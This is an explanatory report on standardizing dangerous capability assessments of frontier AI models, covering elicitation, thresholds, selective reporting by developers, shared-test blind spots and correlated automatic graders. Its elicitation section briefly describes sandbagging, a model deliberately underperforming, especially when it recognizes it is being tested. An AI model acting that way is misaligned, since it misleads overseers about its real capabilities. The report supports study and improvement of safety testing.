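# Whether dangerous capability assessment of AI models should be standardized

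## What a dangerous capability assessment is and what could be standardized

A dangerous capability assessment tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. Developers look mainly at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sophisticated hacking, and models that could carry out AI research on their own. The companies that train the most advanced ("frontier") models run these assessments before release and use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs. Each company largely uses its own approach, and evaluations differ substantially in method, purpose and terminology, according to the *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' own association. People disagree about whether developers should follow a standard, meaning an agreed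 rule for assessment, in good part because they use the word "standard" for different things.

The question is pressing in late 2026 because most testing still happens inside the companies, while several governments and the largest developers now call for common rules (Business Standard, November 2026). In September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). In November a handful of governments and ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) and pledged to develop and follow common technical standards; the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed (BetaKit, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*). Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind,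 has made a separate proposal for common testing. American and Chinese officials planned to discuss sharing test methods at a summit in November (VOA, 2026, *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*). The US government's testing centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research (Associated Press, 2026, *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*).

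### One assessment, step by step

Biology is a good example because Anthropic described one such assessment in detail in the September 2026 system card (the safety document released with a model) for Claude Mythos 5.1.

An assessment starts with a threat model, which describes who might cause the harm, by what route, and what stops them today. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares the route to a ladder. An actor already has some rungs, such as money, training or a laboratory, and the model supplies others. On this view, a model's skill is a dangerous capability only if it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. Anthropic considers both a person with roughly an undergraduate science degree who wants to make a known weapon and a well-resourced team that wants to make a new one. Another competent developer could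 study only the novice, or could worry about someone stealing a weapon instead of making it, and every later step of the assessment would change.

A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which a developer must add safeguards or hold back. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known weapons with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a team would otherwise need to develop novel ones. OpenAI's "High" threshold also concerns novices, but it measures the model's help against the tools available in 2021 (*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, 2026). A developer that used today's internet, including free chatbots, as its baseline would probably record a smaller gain from the same model. Some thresholds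 include no numbers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marks down one about a person "with only introductory biology experience" for this reason.

These differences make developers' verdicts hard to compare. *BioTIER* (2026) reports that OpenAI treats GPT-5.5 as High in biology, while Google DeepMind places Gemini 3.1 Pro below its critical level. A reader cannot tell from this whether the models or the thresholds differ.

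The developer must then choose its tests, and there are four main kinds:

- Question sets, or benchmarks, pair fixed questions with answers or scoring rules (together, the test set). They are cheap and quick to run.
- Agent tasks give the model a long job and the tools to do it, such as planning a multi-step laboratory process from start to finish.
- In expert red-teaming, specialists play the attacker and probe what the model will give them.
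- Uplift trials measure how much a model helps people. One group works with the model, a control group works without it, and the difference between them is the uplift.

Anthropic used all four for Mythos 5.1, but many developers stop earlier. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes a rough escalation. A developer first compares a new model with an older one already judged safe, then tests for particular bottlenecks if the comparison leaves doubt. The last stage, simulating a large part of an attack, is expensive and follows only if no bottleneck remains. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) listed such a trial for only one of seven developers, Anthropic, which had given groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon.

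Even two uplift trials can suggest different levels of risk. In one that CSIS cites, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In another, 153 participants did laboratory work, and access to mid-2025 models did not significantly affect whether they completed the full sequence of steps. A developer that ran only the first trial would have been more alarmed than one that ran only the second.

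Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's full ability in a test through prompts, tools, extra training or computing time. It matters because a model that refuses a question gets the same score as one that cannot answer it. Anthropic therefore ran many of its tests on an earlier "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5.1 that lacked the usual safeguards, though even that version occasionally refused or underperformed. A low score may also come from sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. The developer may design the model to sandbag, or the model may do so on its own, which is easier if it recognizes that it is being tested (evaluation awareness).

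The Frontier Model Forum says elicitation should match what a realistic adversary could achieve, which leaves plenty of room for interpretation. On a task to design RNA sequences, Anthropic allowed the model two hours of tool use and one million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). Outside reviewers thought this was too little in *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*. They estimated that the human comparison group had two to ten times the resources, a rough figure based on comparing token prices with researchers' hourly pay.

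The harness is the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions during a test. Changing it can change the results even if the model stays the same. Anthropic recently updated its implementation of the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions that include images, to support the reasoning settings of newer models. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on the old version, but they scored 0.55 and 0.59 on the new one, reversing their order. Anthropic does not consider the shifts meaningful, which seems fair for its own purpose, since all four scores are far above the level it counts as notable. But shifts like these would be a problem for anyone using such scores to rank two companies' models.

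Scoring also involves judgment. Anthropic treats any score above 0.80 on its two long virology tasks as notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. If the threshold had been 0.85, the model would have exceeded it on only one task. On a third test, about screening DNA orders, Anthropic doubts its automatic grader, which may reject some workable designs and pass some that would not work. The company plans to drop that test.

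A raw score means little without a human baseline. On the virology questions, experts averaged 0.221 and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58. The significance of that gap depends on which experts were tested, how much time they had, what incentives they were given, and whether they could look things up. Developers can reasonably make different choices on each of these. The comparison group also matters. In a tabletop exercise on a crop disease, Anthropic compared general biologists with plant specialists, both of whom had the model's help. The specialists did slightly better, but the graders could not reliably tell which group had produced which work.

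Finally, someone has to decide what the evidence shows. The evidence for Mythos 5.1 was not conclusive by itself. Two chemistry experts rated the model's help as comparable to that of a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it zero. Anthropic concluded that the model falls short of CB-2, citing weak original ideas and mistakes that only an expert would catch. It could not be certain about CB-1 and applied the safeguards anyway. Three months earlier, Anthropic had called the CB-2 decision on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". The outside reviewers accepted the Mythos 5.1 verdict but objected that the company had reached it with perhaps fewer than ten experts and no third-party check.

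Companies also choose what to do when an assessment is inconclusive. Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because it could not rule out the danger, according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. A company that required proof of danger before acting could have seen the same data and added no safeguards.

Each of these choices pushes the result toward either a miss, which fails to show a dangerous capability the model has, or a false alarm, which shows one the model lacks. Weak elicitation and sandbagging produce misses. Contamination, in which test questions or answers reach the training data or reach the model during the test, usually inflates the score, so in this field it tends to produce false alarms. The Frontier Model Forum holds that a miss is worse than additional testing, which is surely right, but caution has other downsides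 too. Anthropic restricted access to some dual-use biology functions of Mythos 5.1 even though it had concluded that the model was below CB-2, and this presumably hinders legitimate researchers.

### Five layers of standardization

A standard could settle nearly all of the choices above. Sorting them into layers helps in deciding which ones it should settle.

| Layer | What developers would share | In the biology example |
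|---|---|---|
| Terms | Definitions | What counts as a "novice" or as "significant help" |
| Reporting | A list of what to disclose about each test | The number of experts, the model version, the token budget |
| Procedure | Rules for running an assessment | Test a version without safeguards; fix the scoring rules beforehand |
| Specific tests | The same test sets, tasks and harness | Everyone runs the same virology questions in the same software |
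| Pass marks | The score that triggers safeguards | Above 0.80 on the long virology tasks |

Each layer in the table constrains developers more than the one above it, and the lower layers depend on the upper ones. A common pass mark of 0.80 is useless if two companies run different tests, or the same test in different harnesses. The upper layers do not depend on the lower ones, since companies can share definitions and a reporting format and still test however they like.

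Work on the upper layers is furthest along. The Frontier Model Forum's taxonomy is an attempt at common terms. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. The signatories of the Paris Declaration promised a public repository with a standardized format for comparing risk assessments, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*. For procedure, *Evaluation Cards* (2026) gathers recommendations for evaluations, from design to publication. A single document can span several layers. In the related field of fairness testing, a draft from the engineering association IEEE combines definitions, metrics and test cases, according to *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025).

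An industry-wide pass mark, however, would require every developer to specify in advance which evaluations would show that a model has passed a threshold. Anthropic is one of the most forthcoming developers, but *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* points out that its current policy, unlike earlier versions, no longer does this. The 0.80 mark is a signal for the company's own judges and does not bind them.

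In this debate, a common floor is the minimum testing that every covered developer must do. It could consist of procedures, specific tests or both. Evaluation monoculture means that most developers and evaluators rely on the same tests, tools or test vendors, so one flaw affects them all. The risk is greatest if specific tests are standardized and slight if only terms are. A living standard has a built-in process for frequent revision. Specific tests need this more than definitions do, because models improve and soon score near the maximum on the tests.

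### Who writes the standard, and who must follow it

Two more choices apply at every layer: whether a standard is voluntary or binding, and whether industry, a government or a standards body writes it. Government rules can be voluntary. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes one example, the White House framework of August 2026, which covers tests of models' hacking abilities. Outsiders could not judge the framework when it was announced, because the White House had disclosed neither the document nor the metrics, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026).

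California and the European Union have adopted binding rules, which Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* contrasts with the voluntary federal process. California's frontier AI act, passed in 2025, still leaves much undecided, and Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that how the state implements it will affect AI governance well beyond its borders. The industry plans to create its own standards authority.

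Someone has to check that developers follow the rules, whoever writes them. This could be an independent verification organization, an outside body licensed or recognized to judge a developer's safety practices. Current arrangements are looser. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has signed agreements giving four outside evaluators deep access to its internal models and systems, but the Associated Press notes that the companies can limit such evaluators' access and do without their evaluations. The four will mostly study whether models behave as intended and whether OpenAI's monitoring works, so even full access would not give the industry a common test for dangerous capabilities.

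Some disagreements shrink once these layers are separated. The Frontier Model Forum writes that any methodology that rigorously links evidence to safety conclusions "may be equally valid", but the same report says that developers run and score benchmarks inconsistently, and it looks forward to robust evaluation standards. These positions are consistent if the Forum wants common terms and careful procedure but no compulsory set of tests. CSIS wants the US testing centre to coordinate protocols for comparing what novices, experts and states can do with and without a model. That is mostly a demand about procedure, and the Forum could accept much of it. The Canadian law professor Florian Martin-Bariteau told Global News that the Paris Declaration will not work. He said he had nothing against its content, but he objects that nobody has to obey it.

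*Evaluation Cards* recommends pre-registration, in which testers fix their protocol before they see any results so that they cannot adjust the criteria to suit the outcome. The Frontier Model Forum sees the same benefit but warns that pre-registration may sometimes be undesirable, because testers in such a new field often discover an experiment's flaws only while running it.

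## The case for a minimum standard: stopping developers from choosing favorable tests

A developer can reach a reassuring result without falsifying anything, and pre-registration is one answer to this wider problem. The main argument for a common minimum standard is that it would take some of the choices about testing away from the company that benefits from the result.

### How accurate results can mislead

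A developer can make a model look safer by choosing how hard the test is. A very hard test gives a low score, which looks safe by itself. An easy test can also reassure if the developer is arguing that a new model is no more capable than an older one it considers safe, because both models score near the maximum and the difference between them disappears. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes what may be a case of this in OpenAI's report on its o3 model. OpenAI ran the Virology Capabilities Test as multiple choice with one correct answer, and o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, which makes the test, later ran both models in a harder format, where the model must pick out every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%.

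Elicitation gives developers even more room to choose methods that favor them. According to Zach Stein-Perlman's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), Meta once ruled out dangerous hacking abilities based on its own tests. When other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation, the score on one set of tasks rose from 5% to 100%. The model turned out not to be dangerous, but Meta's tests could not have shown that. Google DeepMind's score on a test of AI research rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company counted several attempts instead of one. Counting refusals as wrong answers also lowers scores.

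A developer can also choose world-class specialists as the human baseline, or leave people out of the comparison. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. (On the virology test the experts had taken the harder format, so that comparison flatters the model.)

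Some developers also don't say what a test result would mean until they have seen it. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Its o3 model matched or beat experts on three of its four biology tests. Stein-Perlman complains that OpenAI never explained why o3 was still below the threshold, or what score would have put it above.

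Lastly, a developer can run several tests, or one test several times, and publish only the most comfortable result.

### The arithmetic of picking the best result

Suppose a model is dangerous and there are several acceptable tests, each of which independently detects the danger with probability 0.8. A developer that commits to one test in advance will report the danger 80% of the time. A developer that runs k tests and reports only the most favorable result will report the danger only if every test detects it, since a single miss gives it something reassuring to publish. The probability of that is 0.8^k, or 51% for three tests and 33% for five, even though each test is fairly good and every published result is true.

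The same five tests would catch the danger 99.97% of the time if the developer published all the results and treated any alarm as decisive. But if each test also raises a false alarm on one in ten harmless models, this rule would wrongly flag 41% of harmless models. A minimum standard that names a single test in advance would bring the detection rate back up only to 80%.

The assumption of independence exaggerates the effect. Real tests overlap, and if all five miss the same models, choosing among them gains the developer nothing and the figure stays at 80%. But a developer can vary the elicitation, the baseline and the number of attempts, so it may have far more than five results to choose from.

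### What reviewers found in frameworks and reports

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study by the risk management nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve companies' safety policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ran from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%. All twelve scored below 25% on defining, in terms outsiders can check, how much risk they would accept. None promised to let outside evaluators report independently and without suppression.

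The scores are low partly because the criteria are demanding, and SaferAI itself calls them aspirational. The reviewers also read only the policies, so a company with good tests and a vague policy would score poorly. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy.

Reed and colleagues compared the test reports for o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with the STREAM reporting standard. For most tests, two analysts scored the reporting separately. The group then settled disagreements and sent its findings to the companies for comment. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report complied fully or partly. No report met the other seven. None of the three fully described how the developer elicited the model's capabilities, or stated concretely what result would have overturned its conclusion. Without this information, a reader cannot tell whether a developer tried hard to bring out those capabilities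 or whether it could have failed its own test. The sample also makes the industry look better than it is, because the researchers chose these reports for their detail and some other companies had published too little to compare.

Newer reports have similar gaps. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, argue that the most consequential safety claims are often the hardest to reproduce. They point to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026 with a public risk assessment and independent evaluations, but with key sections redacted. Outsiders could not rerun the most important tests. Most evaluation reports also omit the evaluators' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and level of access to the model, according to *Audit Cards* (2025).

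An overall transparency score depends heavily on the rubric. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, used language models to score how complete developers' documentation was, and xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic reached about 80%. Mahule, in *From Claims to Compliance*, checked whether the evidence supported 412 individual claims, and found good support for only 26.3% of the safety claims. The samples differ, and Mahule's came mostly from model cards on the sharing site Hugging Face, so it is weak evidence about the largest developers. Still, a document can include every expected section without explaining what result would have worried the company.

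### Selective choice or ordinary variety?

None of this proves that a developer picked a test for the result it would give. SecureBio recommended the harder virology format only after OpenAI had published the o3 report. Google DeepMind recalculated its own score upward, whereas a company hiding a danger would want a lower score. Anthropic got 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6 on part of a test of AI research where the outside evaluator METR had got 0.51, but Anthropic warned that the scores were not directly comparable. Stein-Perlman calls his elicitation examples "cherry-picked".

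Carelessness could produce much of the same pattern, since a tester who skips a tool or gives up early will get a lower score. Most risk evaluations lean toward underestimating the worst case, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), and that would be true even if every developer were sincere.

Two cases look worse because of their timing. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 set specific capability thresholds. In July the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on hacking tests, and in August it published a final framework without those thresholds. Anthropic said in its report on Claude Sonnet 3.7 that one set of biology questions was too saturated to rule out danger. In the Claude 4 report it did not repeat this and said only that its models were below the threshold on that test. In both cases the company may have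 adjusted its interpretation to suit the result, but it may instead have been revising a bad threshold or editing a report carelessly.

The best evidence that large developers exploit this kind of freedom comes from ordinary benchmarks. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a ranking that developers advertise. The study found that the site let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. Among versions tested privately between January and March 2025, it counted 27 from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google, but none from academic labs.

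Much as in the earlier example, every score includes some luck, so the best of several scores will on average be higher than a single score, even if the versions are equally good. To check this on the real site, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error overlap, so the gap may be due to luck alone, but a company that can keep the better score still benefits. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097.

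There are reasons to be cautious about the study. Most of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard. They never saw the scores of Meta's private versions, so they could not measure how much Meta gained. Their simulations also give inconsistent estimates of the benefit: about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. But the study shows that major companies ran many private tests when the rules allowed it and the public could not see them.

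A developer usually wants a low score on a dangerous capability assessment, and it can report the lowest of several results just as it can report its highest score on a leaderboard. The stakes are larger than on a leaderboard because a bad result can delay a product. The people who run safety tests may well be more scrupulous than those who manage leaderboard entries, but outsiders usually can't check because they rarely learn how many tests a developer ran.

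### How bank regulators handled the same problem

Bank regulators acted without establishing banks' motives. Large banks can use their own models to estimate how risky their loans are, and a lower estimate lets a bank hold less capital against losses. In 2013 the Basel Committee, which writes international banking rules, reported how 32 large banks had assessed the same borrowers. The differences in their estimates could move some outliers' capital ratios as much as two percentage points above or below a 10% benchmark, though most banks were closer to it.

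In 2017 the Basel Committee agreed on an "output floor". A bank can still use its own model, but the risk-weighted assets it reports must be at least 72.5% of the amount given by a standard formula. If the formula gives $100 billion and the bank's own model gives $60 billion, the bank needs capital against $72.5 billion.

An AI equivalent would let developers run any tests they like, but would not let them report much less danger than a shared test shows. This would be harder to design than the banking rule. Regulators can compare banks' estimates with decades of loan losses and express everything in money. There is no similar record of AI-enabled attacks, and no formula for combining a virology score with a hacking score. A crude standard also distorts behavior. If the banking formula treats two loans alike, a bank bound by the floor has some reason to prefer the riskier one, which pays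 more interest.

### Why careful testing puts a developer at a disadvantage

Two companies might each build ten equally dangerous models. One commits to a single test in advance and detects the danger in about eight of them. The other picks the most favorable of five results for each model and reports danger in about three. The first company has to delay or restrict eight models, and its competitor only three. Customers see that the competitor releases sooner and that its models refuse less. A company that raises its standards alone therefore puts itself at a disadvantage, which is why supporters of a minimum standard want it to apply to everyone.

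Some developers' safety policies take competitors into account. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Google DeepMind's policy lets it defend a release by arguing that the model adds little risk relative to competitors. Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely enable" an attack. Anthropic's policy at the time said the company might lower its required safeguards if a competitor lacked equivalent ones. These clauses are understandable, since one company's restraint does little good if the same ability is available elsewhere, but together they give other companies grounds to lower their standards when one does.

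The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached certain danger levels, and that some cite competitors' conduct as a reason. The Index's expert panel wants "a floor of practice" to hold companies to safety under competitive pressure.

However, these are changes in what companies promise to do about a danger, and they do not show that any developer softened a test because of a competitor. The Index also gives some reason to doubt that careful testing does a company severe commercial harm. The panel gave its best grades for risk assessment, a C+ each, to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which are all commercially successful. Perhaps they can afford tests that smaller companies cannot.

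A minimum standard would remove the disadvantage only among the companies it covers. Four of the nine companies in the Index got an F for risk assessment, and three of those (Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai) are Chinese. The Future of Life Institute notes that no binding national rule in China explicitly addresses frontier AI risks. An American standard would do little about competition from Chinese companies unless it also applied to foreign models sold in the United States.

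### Would a floor become a ceiling?

Tests cost money and may bring bad news. Once a rule defines how much testing is enough, developers that now do more might cut back to the minimum.

SaferAI's scores give a rough illustration, although they measure written promises rather than tests. The twelve companies average 19%. If a rule set a floor at the median of 18% and the better companies stayed where they were, the average would rise to 21.5%. If every company settled at 18%, the average would fall only to 18%, but Anthropic and OpenAI would lose almost half their scores. That would be a bad trade, because those two build some of the most capable models. The objection that companies would settle at the minimum is therefore strong against a low floor and weaker against one set near the best current practice.

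A minimum does not always become the norm. Banks, for example, generally hold more capital than the minimum, partly because investors and supervisors worry about a bank that is right at the limit. But investors can see a bank's capital ratio. Outsiders can rarely see how far an AI developer's testing exceeds the minimum, though reporting rules could change that.

### Would a weak floor certify bad practice?

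A weak minimum standard could also do harm by letting a developer present poor testing as approved. SaferAI concedes that a company could satisfy its criteria with a threshold too high to catch anything, or with auditors who lack expertise. A rule that required the virology test but did not specify its format would have accepted the version on which o3 showed no progress over o1. The Index's panel similarly thinks new laws will achieve little if companies treat them as box-ticking.

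California's frontier AI act allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own published framework, which gives developers a reason to promise less. In the August 2025 version of its framework, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in its commitments. A developer that says it "may" use outside testers can decide not to use them without violating its framework.

A minimum standard should be written so that a developer can clearly fail it. It would have to specify at least which version of the model to test, how many attempts to allow and how to count refusals, and require developers to disclose every run. It might also have to name the tests, in which case every developer would depend on the same ones.

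## The case against relying on one set of tests: shared blind spots

Naming the tests leaves a developer less room for favorable choices, but it also creates a risk of evaluation monoculture, in which one flaw can mislead everyone at once. The flaw may lie in the tests, the tools or the vendor, and developers can share any one of these without the others:

- With a shared test set, every user inherits the same wrong answers in the key and the same missing questions.
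- Developers who ask different questions may still share tools, such as an automatic grader or a harness. If the harness cuts off long tasks too early, all of them record low scores.
- A shared vendor or evaluator may build and run tests for several developers, and can make the same setup mistake for each.

Developers can come to rely on the same tests and testers without any rule requiring it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all use the Virology Capabilities Test, and at least four large developers have used the same outside firm for hacking tests. A standard that named specific tests would increase this overlap.

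### Where the idea comes from

Relying on one set of tests is like planting a field with identical crops, which a single pathogen can destroy. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that when companies all screen job applicants with the same algorithm, it can do harm even without an unexpected shock.

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms hire one after the other, in random order, from the same pool of candidates. Each can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm that is more accurate. If both use the algorithm, the second firm to hire gets the second name on the same list. If it had made its own list, it would have judged the remaining candidates independently. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, each firm can do best by using the algorithm whatever the other does, even though the two would hire better people on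 average if both ranked the candidates themselves.

This theorem doesn't carry over directly to safety testing, because developers who use the same test are not competing for the same candidates. Even in hiring, the harm may be modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. The value of a fresh opinion does carry over, because it can correct an error that a second look at the same list would repeat.

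Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, extended the idea to systems that only share components, such as training data. They measured the effect by dividing the rate at which every system fails the same person by the rate expected if the systems failed independently, so a ratio of 1 means that failures coincide only by chance. In their experiments, sharing training data reliably made failures coincide more. Sharing an underlying model had mixed effects, depending on how the researchers adapted the model to each task. Shared components are therefore a good reason to look for shared failures, but they don't guarantee them.

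### Several tests on one model

Suppose a developer gives a dangerous model three tests, each of which misses the danger 20% of the time. If the tests fail independently, all three miss it 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they share every flaw, the second and third tests add nothing, and all three miss it 20% of the time. By the measure Bommasani and colleagues use, that is 25 times the independent rate.

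Real tests probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose half of each test's misses have a shared cause, such as a time limit that is too short in all three. This cause then has a 10% chance of making all three tests miss together. Otherwise, each test misses independently with probability 1/9, which keeps its overall miss rate at 20% (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2). The chance that all three miss is 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³, or about 10%.

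| Number of tests | All miss, if independent | All miss, if half the misses share a cause | All miss, if every flaw is shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% | 20% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.0% | 20% |

If the tests share a cause of failure, the second test lowers the risk a lot, but the next three together lower it by only about one percentage point. More tests cannot bring the risk below 10% unless someone finds and removes the shared cause. Each extra test also adds false alarms.

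### One test for five developers

Suppose five developers have each built a dangerous model, and the models are similar enough that a shared test would catch all of them or none. If the test misses 20% of the time, there is a 20% chance that all five models get through and an 80% chance that none do.

If each developer instead uses its own test, and the five tests are equally good and err independently, the chance that all five models get through is about 0.03%. But the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%.

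| Arrangement | At least one model missed | All five missed | Average number missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared test | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| Five independent tests, one per developer | 67% | 0.03% | 1 |
| The shared test plus each developer's own | 13% | 0.006% | 0.2 |

On average, the first two arrangements miss the same number of dangerous models and do equally well if harm grows in proportion to the number released. But if a single release is enough for catastrophe, the shared test is much safer. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs only one model that will help, and can try all five. Having developers use different tests doesn't by itself protect against this, because each model still undergoes only one test.

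Using a variety of tests helps people discover that one of them is flawed. If five developers use independent tests, then almost every time one test misses a dangerous capability, at least one other detects it, and the disagreement gives researchers a reason to look again at the developer that found nothing. If all five use the same test and it misses the capability, they all report the same reassuring result, and nobody learns of the flaw until someone examines the test itself or a real attack exposes it.

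However, a disagreement between assessments is useful only if people can interpret it before the models are released, which outsiders can't do with OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's differing verdicts on biology. For using different tests to help warn of danger, developers would need to report their methods in comparable detail.

In the last row of the table, developers use a shared minimum test and are free to add their own. A model gets through only if it passes both the shared test and its developer's, so this arrangement does better on every count. However, it requires twice as much testing, and the figures are optimistic if the two tests share flaws. If developers dropped their own tests, the results would be the same as in the first row.

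Another assumption in the comparison is that a shared test is no better than the ones it replaces. Developers that pool their money and experts might build a test that misses fewer dangerous capabilities.

### Automatic graders often make the same mistakes

Many AI tests use language models to grade answers, because experts are slow and expensive. Using graders from several companies may not avoid a shared flaw, because different companies' models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one multiple-choice leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

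Models from the same company tended to agree more, but models from different companies could also make the same errors. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also had more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. Wrong answer keys may explain some of this correlation, because two models that both give the correct answer will both be marked wrong if the key is wrong.

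Kim and colleagues then tried using models as judges, with the judge's own answers in place of an answer key. Each judge overrated models weaker than itself because it shared some of their mistakes. It underrated stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own answers were wrong. The second error is more worrying in a dangerous capability assessment, because the newest model may well be stronger than its grader. The grader could then understate the model's abilities, and developers using similar graders would all make the same mistake.

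Giving the judge explicit criteria should help, but it may not be enough. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, another kind of automated judge, and found that the two made correlated errors. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model. The researchers could not tell whether the cause was shared training, an overly literal reading of the criteria, or something else. The human raters disagreed among themselves on some items, so some of the apparent errors may have come from the human ratings rather than the automated judges.

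A panel of judges also provides less information than its size suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language-model judges. By a standard approximation, n judges with an average correlation of r provide as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent judges. The ten judges are then equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, which matches what the researchers report. At the same correlation, even a thousand judges would be equivalent to fewer than five.

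Voting can make matters worse. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the best single judge did better than the whole panel because several weaker judges with similar errors could outvote it. Hossain and colleagues recommend checking the judges on a small set of examples with trusted answers to find which mistakes they share before relying on their agreement.

These results come mostly from ordinary tasks. Kim and colleagues used general-knowledge questions and résumés, so their exact figures may not apply to virology or hacking tests. But dangerous capability assessments also use automatic graders, and Anthropic already doubts the grader in its DNA-ordering test.

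### The errors in FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. It shows how many errors can survive in a carefully made test, though it does not test for dangerous capabilities. In June 2026 its maker, the research group Epoch AI, released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The group corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338 (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, 2026).

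Human checks had missed most of the errors in FrontierMath. Early reviews suggested that about one problem in 20 needed correction, according to *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a blog post by the marketing agency Digital Applied. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of these errors were real. The final figure, after human review, was higher. By then researchers had been citing FrontierMath scores for about a year and a half.

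The errors mostly made models look weaker than they were. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board in the new version, while the ranking of the models stayed similar. Digital Applied gives the example of GPT-5.5, whose score on the hardest problems rose from about 35% to 72.5%. The two figures come from different reports and have wide margins of error, but the increase is large.

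If a dangerous capability test had errors like these, it would miss dangerous capabilities. If regulators had set a threshold of 50% on the hardest problems, GPT-5.5 would have scored far below it on the old version and far above it on the new one, and the same errors would have lowered the scores of every other developer's model. A ranking can still be accurate despite such errors because they affect all models in roughly the same way, but they make a fixed threshold unreliable. This is a particular problem for safety testing, which has to determine whether a model has reached a dangerous level.

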